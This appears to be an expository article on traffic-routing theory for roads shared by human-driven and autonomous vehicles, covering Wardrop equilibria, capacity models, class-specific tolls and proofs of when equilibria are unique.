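# Routing and pricing when human-driven and autonomous vehicles share roads and pay different costs

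## How traffic settles into an equilibrium, and how a second class of vehicle enters the model

Mixed autonomy is traffic in which human-driven and autonomous vehicles use the same roads. Vehicles of both classes suffer the same delay when they are in the same queue, but they can take up different amounts of road, because software may follow the vehicle in front more closely or less closely than a person does. They may also pay different tolls and running costs. Both differences affect which routes vehicles take, how much time traffic as a whole loses, and which charges could reduce that loss. Economists and traffic engineers developed the core of the theory behind these questions between 1920 and the 1950s, for roads on which all vehicles were alike.

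### Networks, flows and Wardrop's condition

In this theory, a road network consists of junctions and the one-way roads between them. Each origin-destination pair has a fixed demand, meaning that the number of vehicles making the trip each hour does not depend on traffic. A route is a chain of roads from the origin to the destination. "Delay" means the whole travel time on a road, including the time the drive would take even on an empty road, and it rises with the flow of vehicles on the road. A route's delay is the sum of the delays on its roads.

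Each traveller is a negligibly small part of the flow (game theorists call such a model "nonatomic"). A driver who switches routes therefore does not change anyone else's delay, and the flow can split between routes in any proportion.

In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), Wardrop described two ways traffic might divide among routes. In the first, now called the Wardrop equilibrium or simply the equilibrium, all the routes in use take equally long, and no unused route would be quicker. Wardrop thought this quite likely in practice, since traffic should settle where "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". The second is the optimum, the routing that a planner with full control would impose to make the average journey time as short as possible. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, trace the idea of the equilibrium back to an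 1841 book by J. G. Kohl and a 1924 article by the economist Frank Knight.

Real drivers may not fully behave like this. Wardrop conceded that road conditions and comfort also matter. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, suggest treating the equilibrium as a steady state, which daily rush-hour commuters probably come closest to reaching. When Correa and Stier-Moses wrote, few experiments had tested whether people choose routes as the theory predicts.

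In 1956 Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten proved that an equilibrium always exists when the delay on each road is a continuous function of its flow and never falls as flow rises. For each road, take the area under its delay curve from zero up to the current flow, and add these areas over the network. The equilibria are exactly the flows that minimize this sum. It follows that if a network with one class of vehicle has several equilibria, every road has the same delay in all of them, so a given trip takes the same time in each.

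### Pigou's two roads

The equilibrium and the optimum can differ even on a very small network. The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who described two roads between the same two towns in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In the modern version, one unit of traffic makes the trip. The first road is long and wide and always takes 1 unit of time. The second is short and narrow and takes x units, where x is the share of the traffic on it.

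The narrow road is quicker than the wide one unless everyone takes it, in which case both take 1. So everyone ends up on the narrow road, and the total delay is 1. A planner would instead choose the share x of traffic on the narrow road to minimise x·x + (1 − x)·1. The slope is 2x − 1, which is zero at x = 1/2. Half the traffic then takes 1/2 and the other half takes 1, for a total delay of 3/4. Compared with the equilibrium, half the travellers save half their time and nobody is worse off. But travellers choosing their own routes would not keep to this split, because anyone on the wide road would gain by switching.

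The ratio of the two totals is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. The largest such ratio over a whole set of networks is the price of anarchy. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed this worst-case comparison in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a network of any size where each road's delay is a constant plus a multiple of its flow (affine delay).

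Correa and Stier-Moses give a short proof that later work on two classes adapts. It compares the equilibrium flow f on each road with the optimal flow g, holding the road's delay, given by a function t, at its equilibrium value t(f). Travellers are already on a quickest route at these fixed delays, so moving them to the optimal routes cannot lower the total. The sum of t(f)·f over all roads is therefore at most the sum of t(f)·g. This second sum equals the optimum's true total delay plus the sum of g·(t(f) − t(g)). With affine delay, g·(t(f) − t(g)) is never more than a quarter of t(f)·f. The equilibrium total is then at most the optimum total plus a quarter of itself, so it is at most 4/3 of the optimum total.

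Steeper delay functions allow more waste. If the delay on the narrow road is x^p instead of x, the equilibrium total stays at 1. But a planner can move a small fraction of the traffic to the wide road and cut the delay on the narrow one to nearly zero, so the ratio of the equilibrium total to the best possible total grows without limit as p rises. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives the exact worst case for each power, which is about 2.15 for the fourth power, a common choice among road planners. These are limits for badly designed networks, and we can infer little from them about a typical one. In Wardrop's hypothetical example with three routes, the best possible routing had no great advantage.

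A toll can close the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum. Each additional vehicle on a road slightly delays the vehicles already there. Drivers take their own delay into account but have no reason to consider the delay they add for others. A marginal-cost toll charges them for that added delay. It equals the flow on the road times the rate at which delay rises with flow, both taken at the optimum. On Pigou's narrow road the optimal flow is 1/2 and the rate is 1, so the toll is 1/2, with money measured in units of time. The narrow road now costs x + 1/2 and the wide one costs 1. These costs are equal at x = 1/2, so the equilibrium is now the optimum. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved that such tolls make the optimum an equilibrium on any network of this kind.

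The result depends on the flow at which the authority calculates the toll. If it measured today's flow of 1 and charged a fixed toll of 1, everyone would take the wide road and total delay would return to 1.

According to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou used the two roads to argue that industries with decreasing returns need a tax on output, a claim McDonald judges incorrect. The example became the starting point for analyzing traffic congestion only in the 1950s.

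### From following distance to capacity

So far one vehicle is as good as another. A second class enters the model through the length of road that each vehicle occupies.

Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, take that length to be the vehicle's own length plus the distance it covers during its reaction time. Suppose cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), and that human drivers react in 1.5 seconds and autonomous vehicles in 0.5. A human-driven car then takes up 5 + 45 = 50 metres of road and an autonomous one 5 + 15 = 20. If all cars are human-driven, the road's capacity, usually written m, is 30/50 of a car per second, or 2,160 cars an hour. If all are autonomous, the capacity, usually written M, is 5,400 cars an hour.

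For mixed traffic the capacity depends on what an autonomous vehicle does behind a human driver. In the first capacity model of Lazar and colleagues it closes up behind any vehicle. If α is the autonomous share of the traffic, the average car occupies

α × (autonomous space) + (1 − α) × (human-driven space),

and the order of the cars makes no difference. Radar or laser sensors on the following car could be enough for this, since the car in front has to do nothing.

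In the second model an autonomous vehicle closes up only behind another autonomous vehicle, as it might if the two had to exchange radio messages. Behind a human driver it keeps a human distance. If the two classes arrive in random order, a given car is autonomous with probability α, and the car ahead of it is autonomous with probability α as well. The short spacing therefore occurs with probability α², and the average car occupies

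α² × (autonomous space) + (1 − α²) × (human-driven space).

The squared share makes a large difference while autonomous vehicles are few. With the illustrative numbers above, capacity in vehicles an hour would be:

| Autonomous share | First model (closes up behind any vehicle) | Second model (closes up only behind autonomous vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| 10% | 2,298 | 2,173 |
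| 50% | 3,086 | 2,541 |
| 90% | 4,696 | 4,202 |
| 100% | 5,400 | 5,400 |

At a 10% share, the first model gives a gain of about 6% and the second well under 1%. In the second model, a human driver also takes up more road late in the transition. One human-driven car in a stream of autonomous ones needs 50 metres and increases the space needed by the car behind it from 20 metres to 50, so it uses 80 metres of road in all.

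Autonomous vehicles could try to change the random order assumed here. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) treats the first model's capacity as an upper bound that vehicles following the second model's rule approach when they bunch together. Lazar and colleagues likewise expect capacity to fall between the two models when vehicles actively regroup. Most theorems about mixed autonomy use the first model, largely because its delay function is much simpler.

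### From capacity to delay

The link from capacity to delay is a formula that the US Bureau of Public Roads published in its *Traffic Assignment Manual* of 1964:

delay = (free-flow time) × (1 + 0.15 × (flow / capacity)^4).

The 0.15 and the power of 4 are the usual values, but planners can fit others. Capacity here is a reference level that flow can exceed. A trip takes 15% longer than on an empty road when flow equals capacity, and 3.4 times as long when flow is twice capacity.

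Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, put the capacity of mixed traffic into this formula. In terms of m and M, the first model's capacity is mM / (αm + (1 − α)M). Write f_h for the human-driven flow and f_a for the autonomous flow, so that α = f_a / (f_h + f_a). Dividing the total flow by the capacity gives

(f_h + f_a) × (αm + (1 − α)M) / (mM) = f_h/m + f_a/M.

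The share α has dropped out, and each class simply uses up its own fraction of the road. In the general form that later papers use, the delay is

a + γ (f_h/m + f_a/M)^β,

where a is the free-flow time and γ and β set how strongly and how steeply congestion bites. With the Bureau's usual values γ is 0.15 times a, and β is 4. With β = 1 the delay is affine, the case that Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, work with.

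On a road with a free-flow time of 10 minutes, the capacities computed above and 2,160 vehicles an hour, the trip takes 11.5 minutes if all the vehicles are human-driven. If half are autonomous, the bracket falls from 1 to 0.7 under the first model and the trip takes about 10.4 minutes. Under the second model, the bracket falls to 0.85 and the trip takes about 10.8 minutes. The second model's bracket equals (f_h + f_a)/m minus a term that depends on the square of f_a, so it is no longer a plain sum of the two flows.

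Lazar and colleagues list several weaknesses of the formula. Delay always rises with flow, whereas in a real jam few vehicles get through and the delay is still long. The formula also leaves out queues that spill back from one road onto the next. The only benefit of autonomous vehicles it includes is shorter gaps, although they might also smooth out stop-and-go waves. The model is better suited to studying how traffic divides between routes over a whole rush hour than how a particular jam forms.

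### Two ratios for one difference

For each road, Mehr and Horowitz define the capacity ratio µ = m/M, which measures how much room an autonomous vehicle takes relative to a human-driven one. If an autonomous vehicle takes 20 metres and a human-driven one takes 50, µ is 0.4. Autonomous vehicles take less room whenever µ is below 1. Since f_h/m + f_a/M equals (f_h + µf_a)/m, the delay depends only on the weighted flow f_h + µf_a, in which each autonomous vehicle counts as µ of a human-driven one.

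Papers define this ratio in opposite directions, so comparing their results requires checking which definition each one uses. Mehr and Horowitz credit the idea to Lazar and colleagues, whose 2017 paper uses M/m for each road, so that 0.4 becomes 2.5. In their 2018 paper, Lazar and colleagues define the degree of asymmetry k for the whole network as the largest factor, over all its roads, by which one class takes more room than the other. It is never below 1, and it doesn't indicate which class takes more room. A network has k = 2.5 whether µ is 0.4 on every road or 2.5 on every road. Lazar and colleagues allow for the second case because autonomous vehicles might keep longer gaps than people do on residential streets, to protect pedestrians. They expect k to lie between 1 and 4 in practice, though whether the vehicles now on sale follow closely at all has to be measured.

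The spacing rule suggests that µ varies with the speed of the road, although many theorems assume it is the same on every road. At 30 metres a second, the illustrative cars occupy 20 and 50 metres, so µ is 20/50 = 0.4. At 10 metres a second, the same cars occupy 10 and 20 metres, so µ is 0.5. Identical vehicles therefore have different capacity ratios on a motorway and on a city street, because reaction time affects spacing more at higher speeds.

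Mehr and Horowitz note that an equilibrium still exists with two classes because delay is continuous and rises with the flow of each class. However, the equilibrium delay on each road is no longer guaranteed to be unique, as it is with a single class. Beckmann's method of minimizing the area under the delay curve also stops working when the two classes add different amounts to the same delay. The price of anarchy has no upper limit unless k is bounded.

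### What each class pays

Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy*, add money to the model. On each road a human-driven vehicle pays τ_h and an autonomous one pays τ_a, and a traveller's route cost is

- for a human-driven vehicle, the delay of the route plus the sum of τ_h along it;
- for an autonomous vehicle, the same delay plus the sum of τ_a along it.

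A road's charge is uniform if it is the same for both classes and class-specific if it differs. Wardrop's condition now holds for each class separately. All the routes a class uses have the same cost for that class, and no other route would have a lower cost for it. The two classes can therefore settle on different routes even though they face identical delays.

On Pigou's roads, suppose half the traffic is autonomous, vehicles of both classes take up the same road space, and only human drivers pay a toll of 1/2 on the narrow road. Autonomous vehicles all take the narrow road, which is quicker and free for them, and its delay is then 1/2. A human driver on that road would face a delay plus toll of at least 1/2 + 1/2, no less than the delay on the wide road, so human drivers take the wide road. Total delay is 3/4, the same as with a uniform toll of 1/2, but the uniform toll does not determine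 which vehicles take which road.

Mehr and Horowitz have in mind prices that a road authority sets, but the algebra is the same whoever collects the money. The charge can also represent the fuel or electricity needed for a road's length and hills, wear on tyres and batteries, or a fleet operator's spending per kilometre on cleaning and remote supervision. It can cover a driver's pay if that goes by distance, but hourly pay fits less well because it grows with the delay and so changes the value of a minute instead of adding a fixed amount. With fixed demand, a charge that is the same on every route, such as an annual licence, does not affect routing.

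Delay and tolls must be in a common unit before a model can add them. Correa and Stier-Moses describe the usual practice, which is to convert tolls into time at the population's average value of time. Mehr and Horowitz assume that all travellers trade money for time at the same rate, which is a strong assumption for mixed traffic. A toll of 6 dollars is equivalent to 18 minutes for someone who values an hour at 20 dollars, and 36 minutes for someone who values it at 10. If passengers who can work or sleep in an autonomous car mind the journey less, the same toll is equivalent to more minutes for them than for human drivers.

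The classes could also have different goals. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026), human drivers minimise their own travel time, while autonomous vehicles minimise the total travel time of all vehicles.

Mehr and Horowitz judge the outcome by total delay, the travel time of all vehicles added up, leaving out charges. Pigou's roads show why. With the toll of 1/2, travellers on the wide road spend 1 in time, and those on the narrow road spend 1/2 in time and 1/2 in money. Everyone's route cost is 1, as it was without the toll, so the sum of route costs does not change. But the toll saves a quarter-unit of travel time, and this is a real gain because the money collected is not lost. Half the travellers pay 1/2 each, which gives the authority 1/4 to spend on roads or hand back.

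That argument applies to tolls, which only transfer money, but not to electricity or tyre wear, which use up resources. When the class-specific charge represents running costs, a routing with the least total delay could still be wasteful overall, for instance if it sent heavy vehicles over a steep hill to save a minute. Total delay is also summed over vehicles rather than people, so a minute's delay to an empty autonomous car counts as much as a minute's delay to a car carrying a family of four.

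## Theory: what different charges do when autonomous vehicles save the same share of space on every road

Suppose that the capacity ratio µ is the same on every road in a network, which is roughly right if traffic moves at similar speeds on all of them. A road's delay, t(w), depends on its weighted flow, w = f_h + µf_a. The charges τ_h and τ_a may differ between the classes and from road to road. Each road then has the same delay in every equilibrium, and each class has the same route cost. But the number of vehicles on a road can differ from one equilibrium to another, and so can total delay.

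### Why there is always an equilibrium

A routing specifies how many vehicles of each class take each route. The set of routings that meet the demand is convex, which means that any blend of two of them, say 30% of one and 70% of the other, also meets the demand. The set is also compact, which here means that flows cannot grow without limit and the set includes its boundary.

Take any routing f, freeze the cost of every route at its current value, and add up what all travellers pay. If somebody is on a route that costs more than their cheapest one, moving them would reduce this frozen bill. If nobody is, no rearrangement can reduce it. So f is an equilibrium exactly when

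c(f)·(g − f) ≥ 0 for every routing g that meets the demand,

where c(f) lists the cost of each route for each class. Mathematicians call a condition of this form a variational inequality.

To find a routing that satisfies this condition, we adjust f by subtracting each route's cost from its flow, then moving to the nearest routing that meets the demand. This shifts vehicles from higher-cost routes to lower-cost ones. The adjustment always stays within the set of routings that meet the demand, and it is continuous when costs are. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that it leaves at least one routing unchanged. That routing is an equilibrium, because if some routing g had a smaller frozen bill, the adjustment would have moved f towards it. *Equilibria on a Congested Transportation Network*, by Aashtiani and Magnanti, uses Brouwer's theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists.

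This argument does not require µ to be the same on every road, or the two classes to affect each other equally. Stella Dafermos introduced the model with several classes in *The Traffic Assignment Problem for Multiclass-User Transportation Networks* (1972), using trucks and passenger cars as an example, but her proof that an equilibrium exists assumed that the classes' effects on each other were symmetric. Braess and Koch proved existence without that assumption in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Asymmetrical Multiclass-User Transportation Networks* (1979). Colombo, Giuzzi and Marcellini proved it for any number of vehicle populations with their own trips, assuming only that costs are continuous, in *Nash Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Multiple Populations and Origins–Destinations* (2024).

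### A function that every equilibrium minimises

Braess and Koch also showed that, without symmetry, convex programming methods such as Beckmann's minimisation do not apply in general. According to Kameda, Li and Altman (2011), in *Optimal Routing for Multiclass Networks*, an equilibrium with several classes solves such a minimisation if and only if one more vehicle of class 1 raises the cost for class 2 by as much as one more vehicle of class 2 raises the cost for class 1.

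In mixed autonomy, the two types of vehicle affect each other's costs asymmetrically. One more human-driven vehicle raises the cost for autonomous vehicles by t′(w), the slope of the delay curve, while one more autonomous vehicle raises the cost for human drivers by only µt′(w). Multiplying all of an autonomous vehicle's costs by µ doesn't change which route has the lowest cost, but it makes both effects equal to µt′(w), which restores the symmetry.

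The function to minimise is then the sum, over all roads, of

∫₀ʷ t(s) ds + τ_h f_h + µ τ_a f_a.

If a small amount ε of human-driven traffic moves from one route to another, this sum, Φ, changes by ε times the difference between the two routes' costs for human-driven vehicles. If the same amount of autonomous traffic moves, Φ changes by µε times the difference between the routes' costs for autonomous vehicles. A small shift can therefore lower Φ exactly when some traveller could lower their own route cost by switching.

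Φ is also convex, because the area under a rising curve is convex and the charges only add terms proportional to flow. A routing that no small shift can improve therefore gives the lowest Φ of any routing in the set, so the equilibria are exactly the routings that minimise Φ.

This step relies on µ being the same on every road. If µ differed between roads, the change for autonomous vehicles would be the sum of µ(t + τ_a) over the roads of a route. Roads with a large µ would count for more in that sum than in the real route cost, so routes could rank differently by this sum than by their real cost. The common value of µ doesn't matter and could even be above 1.

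Every equilibrium has the same weighted flow on any road where delay strictly rises with flow. If two equilibria had different weighted flows on such a road, a half-and-half blend of them would also meet the demand and would have a lower Φ than either, which is impossible if both are minima. The delay on each road and the cost of each route to each class are therefore the same in every equilibrium.

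This is useful in practice. Shimkin notes in *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing* that there are hardly any efficient procedures for finding all the equilibria when there are several, and that traffic is easier to steer when there is only one. Minimising a convex function is routine, and every solution has the same delays. With a common µ, Φ exists whatever the tolls, but in more general models with several user types such a function may not exist. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Potential Functions* (2013) proposes tolls to guarantee one.

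### Costs that differ by a constant

The uniqueness of the weighted flows also follows from a 2001 theorem by Eitan Altman and Hisao Kameda. *Uniqueness of equilibrium on rings* (Meunier and Pradeau, 2012) summarises the theorem as saying that equilibrium flows and costs are unique if users' costs on each road are continuous, strictly increasing and identical up to additive constants. Here, the two classes' costs, t(w) + τ_h and t(w) + τ_a, differ by a constant on each road.

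The theorem assumes that costs depend on the unweighted total of the flows, so Mehr and Horowitz construct an auxiliary network in which the demand for autonomous travel is µ times the real demand and every vehicle takes up the same space. Equilibria of the real network become equilibria of the auxiliary one, where the theorem applies. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, includes this weighting in his model, where a bus may count as two sedans if it does so on every road.

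Milchtaich's proof of the uniqueness result is short and does not use a minimisation. Take two equilibria with weighted flows w and w′. At the costs of the first, neither class could save by adopting its routing from the second, and vice versa. This gives two inequalities for each class. Multiply the ones for autonomous vehicles by µ and add all four. Each charge appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the charges cancel and what remains is

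Σ (w − w′)(t(w) − t(w′)) ≤ 0,

summed over the roads. Since delay rises with flow, the two brackets for a road always have the same sign, and no term can be negative. Every term must then be zero, so w = w′ on every road. If the delay on some road is constant, as on Pigou's wide road, the flow there might differ between equilibria, but the delays and route costs still could not. The argument also works for any number of groups with their own charges.

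The number of vehicles on a road can differ between equilibria, because two autonomous vehicles with µ = 1/2 can change places with one human-driven vehicle without affecting any delay. In an example from Mehr and Horowitz, two identical routes share 2 units of traffic, and the flow on each ranges from 0.75 to 1.25 units across the equilibria. When both classes take up the same space, as in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, two identical roads carry equal numbers of vehicles in every equilibrium, and only the mix of classes can vary.

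Class-specific charges often remove the classes' freedom to trade places between roads. Two classes can trade places between parallel roads only if both are indifferent between the roads, so the difference between the roads' charges must be the same for both classes. Milchtaich proves more generally that, on parallel roads and a few similar layouts, the mixture of users on each road is the same in every equilibrium unless the cost functions have a special relation, as they do when there are no charges or the charges are uniform.

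### When total delay is unique

Total delay counts every vehicle once, however little room it takes up, so unique weighted flows do not guarantee a unique total delay. Mehr and Horowitz settle the question by adding up the route costs of all travellers. Demand is fixed and each class's route cost is unique for each trip, so this sum is the same in every equilibrium. It consists of the total delay and the charges that everybody pays. Therefore

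total delay = a fixed sum − charges paid (in minutes).

If total delay is 50 higher in one equilibrium than in another, travellers must be paying 50 less in charges.

Without charges, there are no payments to subtract, so total delay is unique even if the class split is not. Total delay is also unique when τ_a = µτ_h on every road. Travellers on a road then pay a total of τ_h f_h + µτ_h f_a, which is τ_h times the weighted flow, and the weighted flow is unique. Such a charge is in effect a price for road space, so a vehicle that takes up half the room is charged half as much. This matters for restoring the optimum because marginal-cost tolls have this form when µ is the same on every road.

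A uniform charge τ raises τ(f_h + f_a) on each road. This revenue depends on the number of vehicles, which can vary between equilibria when µ is not 1, so total delay can vary too. Other class-specific charges do not guarantee a unique total delay in general either, but total delay is unique whenever the charges determine the class split.

### A charge of 10 on one of two roads

Two roads connect the same two towns. Road A has a delay of 10 + x minutes and road B a delay of 20 + x minutes, where x is the road's weighted flow, meaning its human-driven flow plus half its autonomous flow (µ = 1/2). There are 10 human-driven and 20 autonomous vehicles, which we treat as flows that can split between the roads in any proportion. The total weighted flow is 10 + 20/2 = 20.

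Without charges, both roads must take equally long. This happens when the weighted flow x is 15 on A and 5 on B, and each trip then takes 25 minutes. Total delay is 30 × 25 = 750 minutes. More than one split of the vehicles gives these flows. Road A could carry 10 human-driven and 10 autonomous vehicles, or 5 human-driven and 20 autonomous.

A charge on road A equivalent to 10 minutes of travel time cancels the road's 10-minute advantage for travellers who pay it. They are indifferent between the roads when x is 10 on each. A then takes 20 minutes and B takes 30.

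If only human drivers pay, all 20 autonomous vehicles take A, which is 10 minutes quicker and free for them. Their weighted flow is exactly 10. The 10 human-driven vehicles take B. Total delay is 20 × 20 + 10 × 30 = 700.

If only autonomous vehicles pay, the classes swap roads. The 10 human-driven vehicles fill road A and the 20 autonomous ones take road B, so total delay is 10 × 20 + 20 × 30 = 800, which is higher than with no charge.

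In both cases the quick road has room for 20 autonomous vehicles or 10 human-driven ones, so keeping human drivers off it gives twice as many vehicles the quick trip. Nobody pays the charge in either case, because everyone liable for it takes road B. When only human drivers are liable, the 10 human-driven vehicles each take 30 minutes instead of 25, but the 20 autonomous vehicles each take 20 instead of 25, so total travel time falls.

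If everybody pays, both classes are indifferent. Road A can carry any number h of human-driven vehicles from 0 to 10, together with 20 − 2h autonomous ones. Total delay is then

20 × (20 − h) + 30 × (10 + h) = 700 + 10h,

which can be anything from 700 to 800. All 30 travellers have a route cost of 30, so the route costs add up to 900 in every one of these equilibria. The charges paid on road A come to 10 × (20 − h) = 200 − 10h, which makes up the difference.

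The model does not determine which of these outcomes occurs. An authority could not tell from travel times, since A takes 20 minutes and B takes 30 in all of them, so it would have to count the vehicles by class.

A small difference between the two classes' charges is enough to determine total delay. If human drivers pay 10 on road A and autonomous vehicles pay 9, autonomous vehicles strictly prefer A and total delay is 700. If autonomous vehicles pay 11 instead, total delay is 800. Running costs count as charges too, so a toll that is the same for everybody could produce either result, depending on which class has slightly higher running costs on A than on B. Halving the charge for autonomous vehicles, in line with the rule τ_a = µτ_h, gives a total delay of 700, the least a planner could achieve here.

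The benefit of charging only human drivers depends on how many of them there are. With 5 human-driven and 30 autonomous vehicles, the weighted flow is again 20. Without charges, x is again 15 on A and 5 on B, every trip takes 25 minutes, and total delay is 35 × 25 = 875. If human drivers must pay 10 on A, all 5 of them take B. The weighted flow on B is still 5, so the 30 autonomous vehicles on A still take 25 minutes and have no reason to switch, and total delay remains 875. This outcome was already one of the equilibria without the charge, and a higher charge would not change it.

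| Who pays 10 on road A | Total delay, 10 human-driven and 20 autonomous | Total delay, 5 human-driven and 30 autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 750 | 875 |
| Human drivers only | 700 | 875 |
| Autonomous vehicles only | 800 | 900 |
| Everybody | 700 to 800 | 850 to 900 |

The same thing happens if the number of vehicles stays at 30 while more of them become autonomous. With no charges, road B has a weighted flow of 2.5 + h/4, where h is the number of human-driven vehicles. Charging human drivers has no effect once h is at or below this flow, which happens when they make up a ninth of the traffic or less, because the autonomous vehicles then balance the two roads whatever the charge.

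### Different values of time work like different charges

A toll that is the same in dollars for everybody can still act as a class-specific charge, because its equivalent in minutes depends on the traveller's value of time. A $5 toll is equivalent to 10 minutes for someone who values time at $30 an hour and 20 minutes for someone who values it at $15 an hour. If human drivers value a minute at v_h dollars and people in autonomous vehicles value it at v_a dollars, a toll of p dollars is a charge of p/v_h minutes for human drivers and p/v_a minutes for people in autonomous vehicles. Dividing a traveller's costs by their value of time does not change which route is cheapest, so the rest of the theory still applies and the weighted flows are still unique.

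Suppose the toll on road A is $5, and the traffic is again 10 human-driven and 20 autonomous vehicles. If human drivers value time at $30 an hour and people in autonomous vehicles value it at $15, the toll is equivalent to 10 minutes for human drivers and 20 for the others. When A takes 20 minutes and B takes 30, human drivers are indifferent and people in autonomous vehicles strictly prefer B. So human drivers fill A, and total delay is 800, more than without the toll. If the two values of time are swapped, autonomous vehicles fill A and total delay is 700. If everybody values time at $30 an hour, total delay can again be anything from 700 to 800. The same $5 toll can therefore lower or raise total delay, depending on which class values time more.

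Whether the toll causes a loss in the first case depends on how we value travel time. The toll raises total delay by 50 minutes, but the people who save time value it twice as much as those who lose it. At $30 and $15 an hour, the total value of the time spent travelling is $250 with or without the toll. In the opposite case, the toll reduces that value from $312.50 to $275.

To set dollar tolls that give charges in the proportion τ_a = µτ_h, an authority needs measurements of how much people in each type of vehicle value their time. With µ = 1/2, equal dollar tolls achieve this proportion only if people in autonomous vehicles value time at twice the rate of human drivers. If they value it at half the rate, the toll for an autonomous vehicle should be a quarter of the toll for a human-driven one. For example, a $5 toll is equivalent to 10 minutes for human drivers who value time at $30 an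 hour. The corresponding toll for an autonomous vehicle is $1.25, which is equivalent to 5 minutes at $15 an hour.

Different values of time also tend to sort travellers. When A is 10 minutes quicker than B and costs $5 more, only people who value time at exactly $30 an hour are indifferent. Those with a higher value take A and those with a lower value take B. In a model where flows and tolls change over time, *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026) likewise finds that no toll can make two groups with different values of time indifferent between two roads at once. In one of its examples, the toll has to jump when it switches from keeping one group indifferent to keeping the other indifferent. The paper also shows that tolls can sustain one routing but not another that puts the same flow on every road, because the two routings distribute the groups differently.

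People within a class also differ in how they value time. The uniqueness proof allows for this because it covers any number of groups with their own charges, and each traveller could be a separate group. Travellers whose value of time is above some cut-off would then use road A, and those below it would use road B. If few people are exactly at the cut-off, the mix of classes on each road is practically determined, and so is total delay.

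Hourly costs can be treated the same way. If a fleet operator spends $15 an hour supervising a vehicle and the passenger values time at $15 an hour, a minute on the road costs them together as much as it costs a driver who values time at $30 an hour. A $5 toll is then equivalent to 10 minutes of travel for both vehicles, provided the fare passes the operator's costs on to the passenger.

The conversion requires each traveller to have the same value of time on every road. A passenger who can read on a motorway but feels sick on a winding road minds a minute on the winding road more. The costs of the two classes then no longer differ by a constant on each road, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply.

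## Theory: why many equilibria appear when the space saving differs from road to road

The uniqueness results for a common µ assume that an autonomous vehicle has the same weight on every road. But the spacing rule gave a ratio of 0.4 on a motorway and 0.5 on a city street. If 100 autonomous vehicles move from the street to the motorway, the weighted flow falls by 50 on the street and rises by only 40 on the motorway. The auxiliary network of Mehr and Horowitz needs a fixed weighted demand, but here that demand depends on the vehicles' routes, which the model has to predict.

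### What the common weight made possible

Game theorists call a function like Φ a potential. When a traveller switches route, the potential rises in proportion to what the traveller loses or falls in proportion to what the traveller gains.

*A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Potential Functions* gives a test for whether a routing game with two classes of vehicle has a potential function. For each road, the test takes how much one more human-driven vehicle adds to an autonomous vehicle's cost and subtracts how much one more autonomous vehicle adds to a human driver's. A potential function exists exactly when, for every pair of routes, including a route paired with itself, these differences add up to zero over the roads the pair shares.

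The previous section made every difference zero by multiplying the costs of autonomous vehicles by the µ that all roads shared. If µ is 0.4 on one road and 0.5 on another, no single factor works for both. Lazar and colleagues conclude that routing games with mixed autonomy do not, in general, have a potential function.

Another property, monotonicity, could have guaranteed uniqueness without a potential. Delays are monotone if, between any two routings, the change in flow times the change in delay, summed over all roads and classes, is never negative. This sum cannot be positive when both routings are equilibria, as in Milchtaich's uniqueness proof. So if it were positive for every two different routings, there could be only one equilibrium.

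The equilibrium would also be stable. Iryo and Watling (2019), in *Properties of equilibria in transport problems with complex interactions between users*, recall Smith's 1984 result that, with one class and delays that rise with flow, traffic settles at the equilibrium if travellers gradually move from slower routes to quicker ones.

Lazar and colleagues use two parallel roads to show that mixed autonomy is not monotone. If x is a road's human-driven flow and y its autonomous flow, the delay is 3x + y on road 1 and 3x + 2y on road 2, plus free-flow times that do not affect the comparison. So µ is 1/3 on road 1 and 2/3 on road 2. Together, the roads carry 2 units of human-driven traffic and 3 of autonomous traffic.

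When the human drivers use road 1 and the autonomous vehicles use road 2, congestion adds 6 to the delay on each road. If the classes swap roads, the added delay falls to 3 on road 1 and stays at 6 on road 2. Road 1 now carries one more unit of traffic, but its delay is 3 lower, so the sum is 1 × (−3) = −3.

This failure involves road 1 alone and would also occur if µ were the same on both roads, but weighting the vehicles would then fix it. If each autonomous vehicle counts as 1/3 of a human-driven vehicle, the weighted flow on road 1 falls from 2 to 1 while its delay falls from 6 to 3, so flow and delay move in the same direction. But the correct weight for road 2 is 2/3, so no single weight works for both roads.

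Two parallel roads with affine delays are a partial exception, because traffic that leaves one road must enter the other. A compromise weight of 1/2 then restores both monotonicity and a potential, but it does not make delays unique. With three parallel roads whose ratios are not all equal, no weight restores either monotonicity or a potential.

### Two roads with a range of delays

Suppose the free-flow times in the example from Lazar and colleagues are both zero. If x₁ and y₁ are the flows on road 1, the two delays are equal when

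3x₁ + y₁ = 3(2 − x₁) + 2(3 − y₁), or 2x₁ + y₁ = 4.

Every split that satisfies this equation is an equilibrium. At one end, all human drivers take road 1, all autonomous vehicles take road 2, and every trip takes 6. At the other, all autonomous vehicles and a quarter of the human drivers take road 1, and every trip takes 4.5. Total delay for the 5 units of traffic therefore ranges from 22.5 to 30. It is lowest when autonomous vehicles use the road where they save the most space.

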